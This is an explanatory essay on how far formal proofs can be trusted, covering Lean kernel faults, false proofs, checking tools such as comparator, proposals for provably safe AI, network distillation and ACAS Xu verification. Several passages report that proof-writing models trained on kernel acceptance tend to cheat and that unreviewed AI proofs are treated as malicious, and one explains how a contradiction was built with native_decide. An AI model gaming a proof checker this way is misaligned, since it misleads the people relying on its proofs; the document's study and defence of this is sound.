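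The disproof was false, and *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes the error to a missing type check. When the kernel processed certain nested data types, it dropped some of their arguments without checking them. Nanoda did check these arguments but had an unrelated fault in how it checked another kind of expression, and the disproof relied on both faults. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so only a slightly outdated version accepted the disproof. Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem to the kernel on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report.

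De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the disproof needed two different faults in two programs. But The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* describes a later case that weakens this argument. Lean's kernel sometimes failed to reject a malformed expression when testing whether something was a proposition, and nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too. A third checker, lean4lean, probably does not have this fault, but it did have the Collatz fault, because its code for nested data types is a port of Lean's own. An up-to-date nanoda would have caught the Collatz disproof, and lean4lean would probably have caught the later false proof, but neither would have caught both.

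Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported that fault and two others that release 4.33.1 fixed. In one, the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that made later results depend on the order of the comparisons. In the other, a counter in Lean's runtime system could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory. The release also requires a newer version of GMP, the library that Lean uses for arithmetic on large numbers, because errors in older versions could lead Lean to wrong conclusions.

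These faults are unlikely to affect a proof written in good faith. Most of them need a metaprogram, code that runs inside Lean while it processes a file. It can pass the kernel a malformed definition that Lean's normal front end would reject. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, the three faults that Selsam reported matter when checking proofs from untrusted sources, but not for projects that only process their own code.

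A language model that writes proofs is an untrusted source in this sense, particularly if its training rewards every proof that the kernel accepts. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), a formal-methods researcher named Max argues that such training reliably produces models that cheat. Max adds that OpenAI may have come across some of the Lean faults through such training, though nobody outside the company knows.

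Brossard writes that the Collatz fault would require a company that had used Lean proofs as certification evidence under DO-178C or the Common Criteria to recheck them with a repaired kernel before relying on them again. Rechecking takes computer time but no new proof work, unless a proof depends on the fault.

### A function with two definitions

In another Lean fault, the kernel worked correctly but the compiled program did not do what the proofs described. For extracted software, this gap between the proved definition and the running program matters more than the Collatz case.

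Where Lean's compiler replaces a definition with handwritten C for speed, proofs still use the Lean version. LeanSearch, a search site for Lean's libraries, shows how this looks for a function that tests whether some bytes are valid text:

```
@[extern "lean_string_validate_utf8"]
def validateUTF8 (a : @& ByteArray) : Bool :=
  (loop 0).isSome
```

The last line calls a loop written in Lean, and any theorem about `validateUTF8` is about that loop. The first line makes the compiled program call a C function instead, so it never runs the loop. The kernel does not check that the C function and the loop agree.

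The function `String.Pos.Raw.extract` takes a text and two positions and returns the part in between. The security company Trail of Bits was trying out GPT-5.6 for code review when it discovered that the function's logical definition and compiled code gave different results. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that this happened for a slice starting at an enormous position, far past the end of the text. The logical definition returns the empty string, since there is nothing there, but the compiled code returned the whole text.

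Suppose an engineer proves that a slice starting past the end of a text is always empty, and writes a file reader that stops when it gets an empty slice. The proof is correct for the logical definition of slicing and needs no unusual axioms. But if a damaged file supplied a large enough starting position, the compiled reader would receive the whole text instead of an empty slice and carry on. Rechecking the proof with other kernels would not reveal the problem, because the fault is a mismatch between the compiled code and the logical definition.

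Trail of Bits used the mismatch to produce a false proof. Lean's `native_decide` command proves a statement by compiling it, running it and trusting the answer. The company used Lean's ordinary evaluator to prove that a certain slice was empty, and used `native_decide` to prove that the same slice contained a sentence. It then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction. Lean's editor marked the result as proved, but the list of axioms behind it had an extra entry for `native_decide`, which showed that the proof relied on the compiler. The engineer with the file reader would get no such warning, because the engineer's proof does not use the compiler.

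An ordinary program would rarely take such a slice, but an earlier fault of the same type required no unusual input. Irving (2025) reported in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* that Lean's compiler turned the largest 64-bit number, 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, into 1. Henrik Böving, who fixed the fault, noted that a function computing 0 − x would also have exposed it. Much control software contains such subtractions.

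Irving found this fault, and a similar one before it, through unit tests of a library he had written in Lean. Tests can catch such mismatches because they run the compiled program. NASA's comparison of the DAIDALUS code with its PVS model served the same purpose. Even Rocq's verified extraction pipeline doesn't cover code that users substitute by hand.

### Where the faults were

The table sorts these faults by layer of the trusted base. Its results for lean-zip, a compression program proved correct in Lean, come from *Who watches the watchers*, which describes 105 million automated test runs by a Claude agent.

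| Layer | System | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Proved code | CompCert's optimising passes | none found |
| | Protocols of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | none found |
| | lean-zip | no memory faults found |
| Specification | IronFleet and Chapar | 2 |
| | CompCert's model of the PowerPC | 2 |
| Proof checkers and their tools | Rocq | 7 |
| | Lean's kernel | 7 |
| | nanoda | 2 |
| | IronFleet's verification tools | 3 |
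| Translation to running code | Lean's string slicing | 1 |
| | Lean's 64-bit integers | 2 |
| Runtime system and libraries | Lean's runtime | 2 (memory counter, buffer overflow) |
| | Verdi's extracted code | 1 (stack overflow) |
| Unproved code around the proved part | CompCert's front end | 6 |
| | Verdi and Chapar | 10 |
| | lean-zip's archive reader | 1 |

Nobody found a case in which proved code violated its theorem while the layers below it worked, but every other layer in the table failed at least once. The table omits hardware only because these searches did not examine it. Developers of a proved monitor would therefore do best to spend their testing time on the code around the monitor, the compiled program, and the program's memory use.

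These numbers do not measure how often proved software fails in service, because they depend on where people looked and how hard. Yang and colleagues remark that they could make a compiler's crash rate as high as they liked by having Csmith write programs that trigger known bugs. Similarly, the eight faults found in Lean in a month do not mean that its kernel had suddenly become worse. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that the Collatz fault came to light when it did because models had become strong enough to find it, and this probably applies to most of the others. Estimating a failure rate would require records of how long proved systems run and how often they fail, which none of these studies kept.

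### Checking proofs from an untrusted source

Lean's developers have responded with stricter ways to check a proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious.

If the author of a proof is honest, the marks in Lean's editor are usually enough to confirm it. A user who wants more assurance can print the list of axioms that the theorem depends on, which exposes the Trail of Bits proof but not the Collatz one. The next step is to run lean4checker, which passes the finished proof through the kernel again and so catches metaprograms that add a theorem without a kernel check. However, Lean's manual warns that the tool assumes Lean's compiled files are well formed, so an attacker could still defeat it with a malformed file.

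For possibly malicious proofs, the manual recommends the tool comparator. The user first writes a short trusted file that states the theorem without proving it. Comparator processes the untrusted proof in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the machine, and exports the definitions and proofs as data with no executable code. It then checks that the theorem matches the user's statement, that it depends only on permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes such a check on a proof about a geometry problem of Paul Erdős, with only Lean's three standard axioms permitted.

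Since version 4.29, Lean has created separately named axioms for each theorem that uses `native_decide`. To include them in the list of permitted axioms, users can allow every axiom whose name fits a pattern. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, the documentation for a similar checking tool, advises against this for untrusted code, because an attacker could give a false axiom a matching name.

Comparator also cannot compensate for a faulty kernel. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*, two of the faults fixed in that release affected comparator users unless they ran an external checker such as nanoda. The public comparator website now runs nanoda by default. The developers publish known false proofs as tests that every checker should reject. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* is based on the fault in how the kernel stored comparisons.

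Extra checkers are less useful the more often they make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result for a Csmith program, but they cite an older experiment in which independently written programs often failed together. Two Lean checkers, Lean itself and nanoda, also accepted the same false proof.

Proving the checker correct would address this more directly. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean project aims to prove that a kernel written in Lean follows Lean's logic. The proof did not yet cover the part with the Collatz fault, and de Moura expects that a finished proof would have exposed it. Kumar's company already uses Candle, a verified proof checker that he helped write, and he published the false disproof as part of the company's launch.

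Lean's developers have also repaired faults quickly. They merged a fix for the memory error in string slicing about three hours after the report, and the two definitions agreed five days later. But users benefit only when they update, and a certified project that has qualified one version of a tool may have to repeat part of the qualification for a new one.

Max and Thomas, a Lean programmer at the Mathlib Initiative, have bet $256 on whether these defences will hold. Max wins if, by September 2027, somebody publishes a flawed AI-written proof that passes comparator and at least two experienced Lean users need 48 hours or more to find the flaw. He would also win with a valid proof of a subtly wrong statement. Thomas expects further kernel faults but thinks experts will spot any false proof sooner. They can inspect the exported data safely in many ways, and at least one of these tends to expose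 a trick. For example, Lean rejects the malformed definition in the Collatz disproof if someone writes it as ordinary source code.

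## Turning what a neural network has learned into verified code

The stricter checks on Lean proofs are meant to let people rely on a proof without trusting its author. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base a plan for controlling advanced AI on being able to do this. Neural networks would discover algorithms, AI would convert them into ordinary code with a machine-checked proof, and people would deploy only the code.

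### The proposal

The plan has three steps:

1. AI discovers algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI turns them into proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a formal specification. The idea goes back to George Necula's 1998 thesis.
3. A global standard makes powerful hardware and operating systems refuse any program without such a proof. Riskier programs have to meet stricter specifications.

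Tegmark and Omohundro compare the last step to drug approval, with the hardware enforcing the rules automatically.

To produce proof-carrying code, somebody has to discover an algorithm, write a specification, write the program and prove that it meets the specification. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro judged that machine learning already beat people at discovering algorithms for many tasks, such as translation and image generation. They wanted people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. They thought the two hard parts were writing the program and proving it correct, and that it was often better to create the code and the proof together. Program extraction is based on the same idea.

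### Speed, trust and conversion

The plan assumes that verified code can run as fast as the network it replaces. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are powerful because of how they learn. Training can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and use this to improve all the parameters together. A search through possible Python programs has no such guide. Once training is over, this advantage no longer matters and the network is just one way to organise a parallel computation, so they expect no loss of performance from replacing it.

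That is reasonable for an algorithm somebody has already found, but it doesn't show that a suitable one exists. Anyone can write out a network as an ordinary program of millions or billions of multiplications by trained constants. Such a program could run as fast as the network, but proving anything about it would be as hard as proving it about the network. The plan needs a program that is as accurate as the network and has enough structure to make a proof feasible. Nobody has shown that such a program exists for translation, for example.

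The plan also assumes that people can trust a proof no matter who wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the proof language Metamath, written in only 300 lines of Python. It can check any proof in standard set theory in time proportional to the proof's length. Finding a proof is much harder, but splitting it into parts helps. Replacing one search through 40 yes-or-no choices with two separate searches through 20 reduces the total number of candidates from about a trillion to about 2 million. Lean's kernel accepted false proofs in 2026, which somewhat weakens the assumption that a proof can be trusted regardless of its author.

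Tegmark and Omohundro also argue, from Gödel's completeness theorem, that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find. This is true in principle of a computer with finite memory, because checking every state either finds a violation or proves the property. But even 300 bits of memory can be in more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so failing to find a proof is weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

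Finally, something has to convert the network into code. One option is for the model to write down what it has learned, much as physicists turned their knowledge of falling objects into equations. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this may require AI of at least human level, since humans are the only species that can do it fairly well, and that some researchers think that would be too late for safety work. The other option is for a second AI to examine the network's parameters and internal activity, an automated form of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

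Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, is more optimistic about models explaining themselves. He says that "cats can't code," whereas people can turn a modest fraction of their knowledge into programs, and he conjectures that the fraction a network can extract grows with its intelligence. He gives no measurements. Even if he is right, the amount left unextracted could still grow. If a network's knowledge increased tenfold while the extractable share rose from 10% to 50%, the remainder would be more than five times as large. The vericoding success rates in the same talk don't test the conjecture, because a person supplied the specification and nobody extracted anything from a trained network.

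### From small networks to Python

Tegmark's group tested the interpretability route on small networks. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present MIPS, a tool that trains a network on a task, works out its algorithm and prints it as a Python program. The networks are recurrent, which means that they read a list one element at a time and keep a hidden state, a set of numbers that serves as memory. At each step, the network computes a new state from the old state and the next input, then computes an output from the new state:

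h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i) and y_i = g(h_i)

Adding two binary numbers shows how MIPS works. It first looks for the smallest network that gets every example right in a test batch of 65,536. It then rewrites the network in a simpler form that behaves the same way, and rounds any parameter within 0.01 of a whole number. Next it collects the hidden states that occur while the network runs. For addition, 10,000 of these states form four tight clusters, so the memory holds two bits. MIPS can now describe f and g by tables of bits, and it searches for the shortest formulas that fit them. The core of the resulting program is:

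```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here `c` and `d` are the next digits of the two numbers, `b` is the carry and `a` is the output digit. The operator `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the school method of adding with a carry, but in base two, and MIPS recovered it from the network alone.

When the memory holds whole numbers, the states form a regular grid, and MIPS has to find its spacing. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all fit 1.5k + 0.2, so they stand for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5.

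Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks with lists of 10 or 20 elements, and it solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given examples and three attempts per task. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS missed. Language models have improved so much since then that this comparison is a poor guide to current ones.

The 52% success rate applies only to networks that had learned their task perfectly, because the researchers discarded all other tasks. MIPS handled addition in base two but failed in bases three to seven. It also failed to find a program that computes the largest number seen so far in a list, although a textbook proof yields one in two lines.

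In some failures, noise in the hidden states put wrong entries in the tables. In others, the network stored information as continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot turn into bits or whole numbers. The computation also grows quickly with the number of bits, because MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to combinations of bits. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. The networks were tiny. For 16 of the tasks, a single number was enough for the hidden state, and the largest state had 81 numbers.

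More recent work extends the approach to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a trained transformer into RASP, a family of programming languages that can express what transformers compute, and then intervening on parts of the program to find a small portion that is enough to do the task. In tests on small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks, the method often recovered a simple, readable program when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those in its training.

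The experiments show that some networks contain recognisable algorithms. But because programmers can already write code for tasks like these, the experiments don't show that anyone can extract an algorithm that people have been unable to write.

### From policies to decision trees

Distillation has also worked for simple control tasks, where a network has learned a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation). *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents a method for converting such networks into decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether a ball is to the left of a paddle, and each path of answers ends in an action. Existing tools can verify trees much more easily than networks.

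Their algorithm, VIPER, lets a tree play the game, records the situations it meets, asks the network what it would have done in each, and trains a new tree on all the data so far. An earlier algorithm called DAGGER works similarly but gives every disagreement with the network the same weight. VIPER weights each situation s by

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s, and Q(s, a) is the reward if it first takes action a. The difference is the cost of the worst possible action. In cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to balance a pole, a wrong push matters little while the pole is upright and still, but can lose the game when the pole is about to fall. VIPER concentrates on the situations where mistakes are expensive, and its trees are about a tenth the size of DAGGER's.

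The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and earned the same reward as the networks on all three test tasks, so distillation cost no measurable performance. The proofs were more limited:

| Task | Proved property | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | Small changes to the input do not change the action | Uses the positions of objects instead of pixels, with no proof that the tree wins |
| Toy Pong, against a wall | The paddle never misses the ball | Needed a slightly longer paddle |
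| Cart-pole | The system returns to its target from a region of nearby states | Uses a polynomial approximation of the physics |

In toy Pong, five numbers describe the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. The proof has to show that any ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. The decision tree played with a perfect score, but the verification tool found a starting position from which it would lose. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by lengthening the paddle, so their final theorem is about a slightly easier game.

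For cart-pole, they used a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and always decreasing as the system moves. The system must therefore approach the target. They also examined whether the pole stays up, but only over ten time steps and with a linear approximation of the physics.

Later papers describe other limits of VIPER. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that its trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), VIPER's deep trees are too large for people to follow by hand, and the method works only with a fixed set of actions. A controller that sets a steering angle would have to choose from a list of angles. The same paper notes that recent methods for games assume that a separate network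 has already identified the objects in the image. In such systems, distillation replaces the network that chooses actions but not the one that interprets the image.

### Matching a network and proving a specification

MIPS and VIPER both copy a network's behaviour, but this does not prove that the behaviour is correct. Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the Python program gave the right answer on every test example. They describe a formal proof for only one program, the binary adder. They wrote this proof by hand in Dafny, and it shows that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including those outside the test set.

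That proof was possible because people already had a definition of addition. If the network had made a mistake on one rare pair of numbers, a perfect copy would have made the same mistake, and trying to prove the copy correct would have exposed it. Without that definition, the researchers could at most have proved that the program agrees with the network, and that proof would have succeeded despite the mistake. Distillation can therefore save the work of finding an algorithm, but somebody still has to write the specification. It also doesn't supply the invariants, which took up most of the proof effort for seL4.

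In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Tegmark and Omohundro, treat this kind of conversion as part of a broader approach they call guaranteed safe AI. The approach combines a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows how far the AI meets the specification in that model. They rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Level 2 is a standard set of tests, level 9 is a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. For strong guarantees, they want at least level 8. On this scale, a distilled program that has only passed tests has no stronger guarantee than a network that has passed the same tests.

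The paper lists replacing neural networks with verified software, for example through distillation, as a complementary approach. Its other methods keep the network and verify or guard it.

### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about a mathematical model and applies to the world only as far as the model does. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a DNA synthesis machine that operates only with a proof of safety. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on an entire human body, starting from extremely detailed measurements. Nobody can run such a simulation or take such measurements. Human-level AI might not help soon enough, because it would only add more experts to problems that human experts have already worked on for decades.

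Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can support a guarantee without being exact. It needs to be a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything that can really happen and possibly more. For example, it can be true that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell, which requires modelling a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann acknowledges that the wider defence system built on it is beyond current capabilities.

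The simulation therefore doesn't have to be exact, but somebody still has to show that the simplified model leaves out nothing dangerous, which may be the hardest part in practice.

In the discussion below Ammann's essay, Omohundro replies with a more modest proposal about DNA. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes no others. Engineers could specify this easily, but the board would have to judge which sequences are safe. This guarantee is also weaker than the one in the 2023 paper, which described designs that were "provably safe for humans".

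Dickson also objects that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. A manufacturing defect or a hidden modification would make the proof irrelevant. Ammann's programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026) lists this among the problems that still need work.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects more directly to replacing networks. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that software written by hand or by AI will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He would gladly use verified software where it performs well, but expects that many tasks will still need another way to manage the risks. The distillation experiments do not refute him, because the distilled programs matched networks only on small tasks.

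Omohundro answers that there is no need to eliminate machine learning. A network could run any computation, but each action it proposed would need a proof that the action meets the specification. A simple gatekeeper would check the proof before allowing the action. This is a stricter version of guarding a network with a runtime monitor, and it keeps the network in the deployed system. It is a stronger defence of proof than the original plan, but it gives up the claim that deployed systems will generally not be neural networks.

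Hatfield-Dodds also complains that supporters cite well-understood systems when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but switch to the dangers of general-purpose AI when arguing that guarantees matter. Ammann accepts a narrower scope. She considers the approach a good fit for electricity grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work that scope would cover, but nobody in the exchange gave a figure.

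In a comment, Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration, which was a fair request. He added that runtime monitoring would be pointless if the guarantees were real. That goes too far, because a guarantee depends on its model of the world, and a monitor can detect when the world stops matching that model.

### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to provide one is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, directed it at first. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for a rule that powerful AI may act only through verified gatekeepers.

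The programme had separate strands for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered a single £18 million grant for the machine-learning strand, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. ARIA then cancelled the strand without awarding the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the skills the grant was meant to develop would probably soon arrive anyway. He had also already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools, which it plans to release as open source.

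ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity its main focus. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because secure software had become more urgent and rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep dangerous AI from becoming openly available. That hypothesis mattered because the demonstrations were meant to offer a safer alternative to releasing such AI as a general chat service. Existing projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

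Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. In her May 2026 thesis, she considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to attacks. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A funding call open until 1 July 2026 invited teams to build and verify security-critical components or to try to break them. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

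ARIA's decisions support the view that AI is making proofs easier to produce, but they provide little support for replacing networks. The new plan is to use AI to write software and proofs, and to keep the network where one controls a physical system. Ammann proposes to verify such systems with neural certificates, which are learned versions of the Lyapunov functions that Bastani and colleagues used for cart-pole. Finding a certificate may take a lot of computation, but checking it takes much less.

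The thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. But by starting with software, ARIA has postponed the hardest test of Dickson's objection, because engineers can describe a program exactly, whereas any model they make of a power grid is only approximate.

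## Collision avoidance, control and perception: where a learned component can be replaced

The prospects for replacing a neural network depend on how exactly engineers can describe the physical situation. They are best for aircraft collision avoidance, where a few numbers giving distance, direction, heading and speed are enough. They are worse for a car that must keep its distance, which needs about as many numbers plus a model of its brakes. Perception is the hardest case, because a photograph of a street has hundreds of thousands of pixel values and no comparable description.

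### A table too large for the aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the standards body RTCA accepted it in September 2018 as the successor to TCAS, which large airliners must carry. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, issues one of five advisories: turn left or right, each at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict".

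Engineers computed the rules for choosing among the five advisories rather than writing them by hand. They modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities, and set a large penalty for collisions and a small one for alerts. An optimisation program then scored every advisory in every state and stored the scores in a table. The aircraft looks up its current state in the table and selects the advisory with the best score.

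Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, wanted a network instead because the table needed too much memory. The original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out reduced it to just over 2 gigabytes, but they judged that older certified aircraft computers needed something under 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. A network with about 600,000 parameters needed 2.4 megabytes and chose a different advisory from the table in 2% of states. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes did so in more than 6%.

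The network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so Julian and colleagues split it into 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and range of times until the aircraft reach the same altitude. They compared the final version with the table in 10 million simulated encounters. In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

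| | Table | 45 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Encounters with an alert | 67% | 65% |
| Encounters in which the advised direction reverses | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Running time | 1 | 0.97 |

The networks therefore matched the table on average. Their job is to reproduce the table, so they also have an exact specification, which most learned components lack. This makes ACAS Xu an unusually favourable case for replacement.

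### What verifiers have proved about the networks

*Reluplex* (2017) used the ACAS Xu networks as the case study for a new kind of verifier. Each neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once it is fixed which of the two every neuron does, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can determine whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. Each network has 300 neurons, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and a verifier must rule out most of them without checking them one by one. If it finds no input that leads to a forbidden output, the network is proven never to produce one in that range.

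One property from this early work is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone.

Verifiers have since become much stronger. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 tools with 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The 186 questions about ACAS Xu have a total time limit of six hours, or about two minutes each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on every neuron's output for a range of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. Researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write the runner-up, vibecheck, over two months.

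In the neural network verification competition, a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers can directly check a reported counterexample by running the network on it. If a tool reports that a property holds, they accept the answer unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The trusted base for a verified network therefore includes the whole verifier, whereas with a proof assistant it would include only the kernel.

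Rounding is a further problem because many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds at every step. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted range. The organisers stopped accepting such inputs in 2026.

Correctly verifying one network output does not show that two aircraft will stay apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the full loop, in which the network picks a turn, the aircraft fly for a second, and the network picks again. They generously assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Working backwards from the collision, they divided the unsafe states into about 1.27 million groups,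 calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, and kept the positions from which the network would have issued the command that led there. If these positions could be traced back to the edge of the system's range, a collision was possible.

They usually found one in under a minute. In one case the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turns it back.

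To make the search finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, headings and speeds before feeding them to the network. They proved this rounded system safe when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system. Random simulation would probably have missed it, because encounters in which one aircraft was climbing or descending towards the other's altitude produced an average of 0.07 collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulations.

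Bak and Tran tested only the networks, not the table, so their results do not show that compression caused the collisions. In many of their cases a slow drone meets a fast intruder, and the table might have failed there too.

### Proofs about how aircraft move

André Platzer and colleagues started from the motion of the aircraft. They use KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for a logic of hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous movement. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) explain in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that checking the ACAS X table for airliners directly would involve at least half a trillion cases. Their group instead defines a safe region for each advisory and proves that following the advisory from any state in that region prevents a near collision.

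Suppose a pilot in level flight, at the same altitude as the intruder, is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. The model assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, so the aircraft reaches the required climb rate after about 3 seconds and is 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. If the two aircraft approach each other at 800 feet per second, the advisory is safe only if they start at least about 5,000 feet apart. The ACAS X specification allows the pilot five seconds to react, which raises the distance to about 9,000 feet.

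*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of the theorem. With L for the safe region, it reads:

```
(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol
```

The star means the bracketed part can repeat any number of times. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test L or keeps the old one. The pilot then chooses an acceleration and the aircraft move. If L holds at the start of the encounter, no sequence of rounds ends in a collision.

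*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reports that Jeannin and colleagues showed the original proposal for ACAS X to be unsafe. The proofs by Jeannin and colleagues assumed that the intruder holds its course, which real pilots may not do. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany although both had received instructions from TCAS. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore treat the encounter as a game and prove that the pilot has a winning strategy whatever the intruder does, within limits on how sharply it can climb or descend. The limits are necessary because no strategy works against an aircraft that is strictly more agile.

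Teuber and colleagues derive a condition on each decision from such a safety proof, then use a verifier to check whether a network ever breaks it in a state the proof covers. If it never does, the theorem also holds for the network, for encounters of any length. They examined eight cases of a vertical collision avoidance system, one for each previous advisory, with the intruder in level flight.

The network was safe in only two cases, after "do not climb" and "do not descend". In each of the other six, the verifier found thousands of regions with counterexamples. In one counterexample, the pilot is following an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute when the network switches to a descent at the same rate. A near collision follows six seconds later. When the intruder was also allowed to climb or descend, even a partial search found failures in the two cases that had passed. The analysis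 left out the "clear of conflict" advisory, so it did not check for missing warnings.

### An exact program in place of the networks

The standard ACAS Xu still uses tables, so its memory problem remains. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) solve much of this problem without machine learning. A binary decision diagram is a branching series of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches merge. It suits these tables because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory.

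Each of the five possible previous advisories has its own table of about 90 million states. Boniol and colleagues encode a state as 30 bits, using a numbering in which neighbouring values differ in only one bit, so that similar states share more branches of the decision diagram. The order in which the diagram tests the bits also affects its size, and automatic reordering cut one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. Each table takes up 944 megabytes, and each finished diagram takes up between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes. The corresponding networks take up only 0.5 megabytes but are slower. On the BeagleBone Green, a small embedded computer, the networks took an average of 514 microseconds per decision, compared with 7 for the diagram.

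The diagrams became about 1.5 million lines of C, which Boniol and colleagues ran on every entry in the tables. The test covered every input, so it establishes that the code agrees with the tables, just as a proof would. Extracting the program from a proof was unnecessary because the specification was a finite list.

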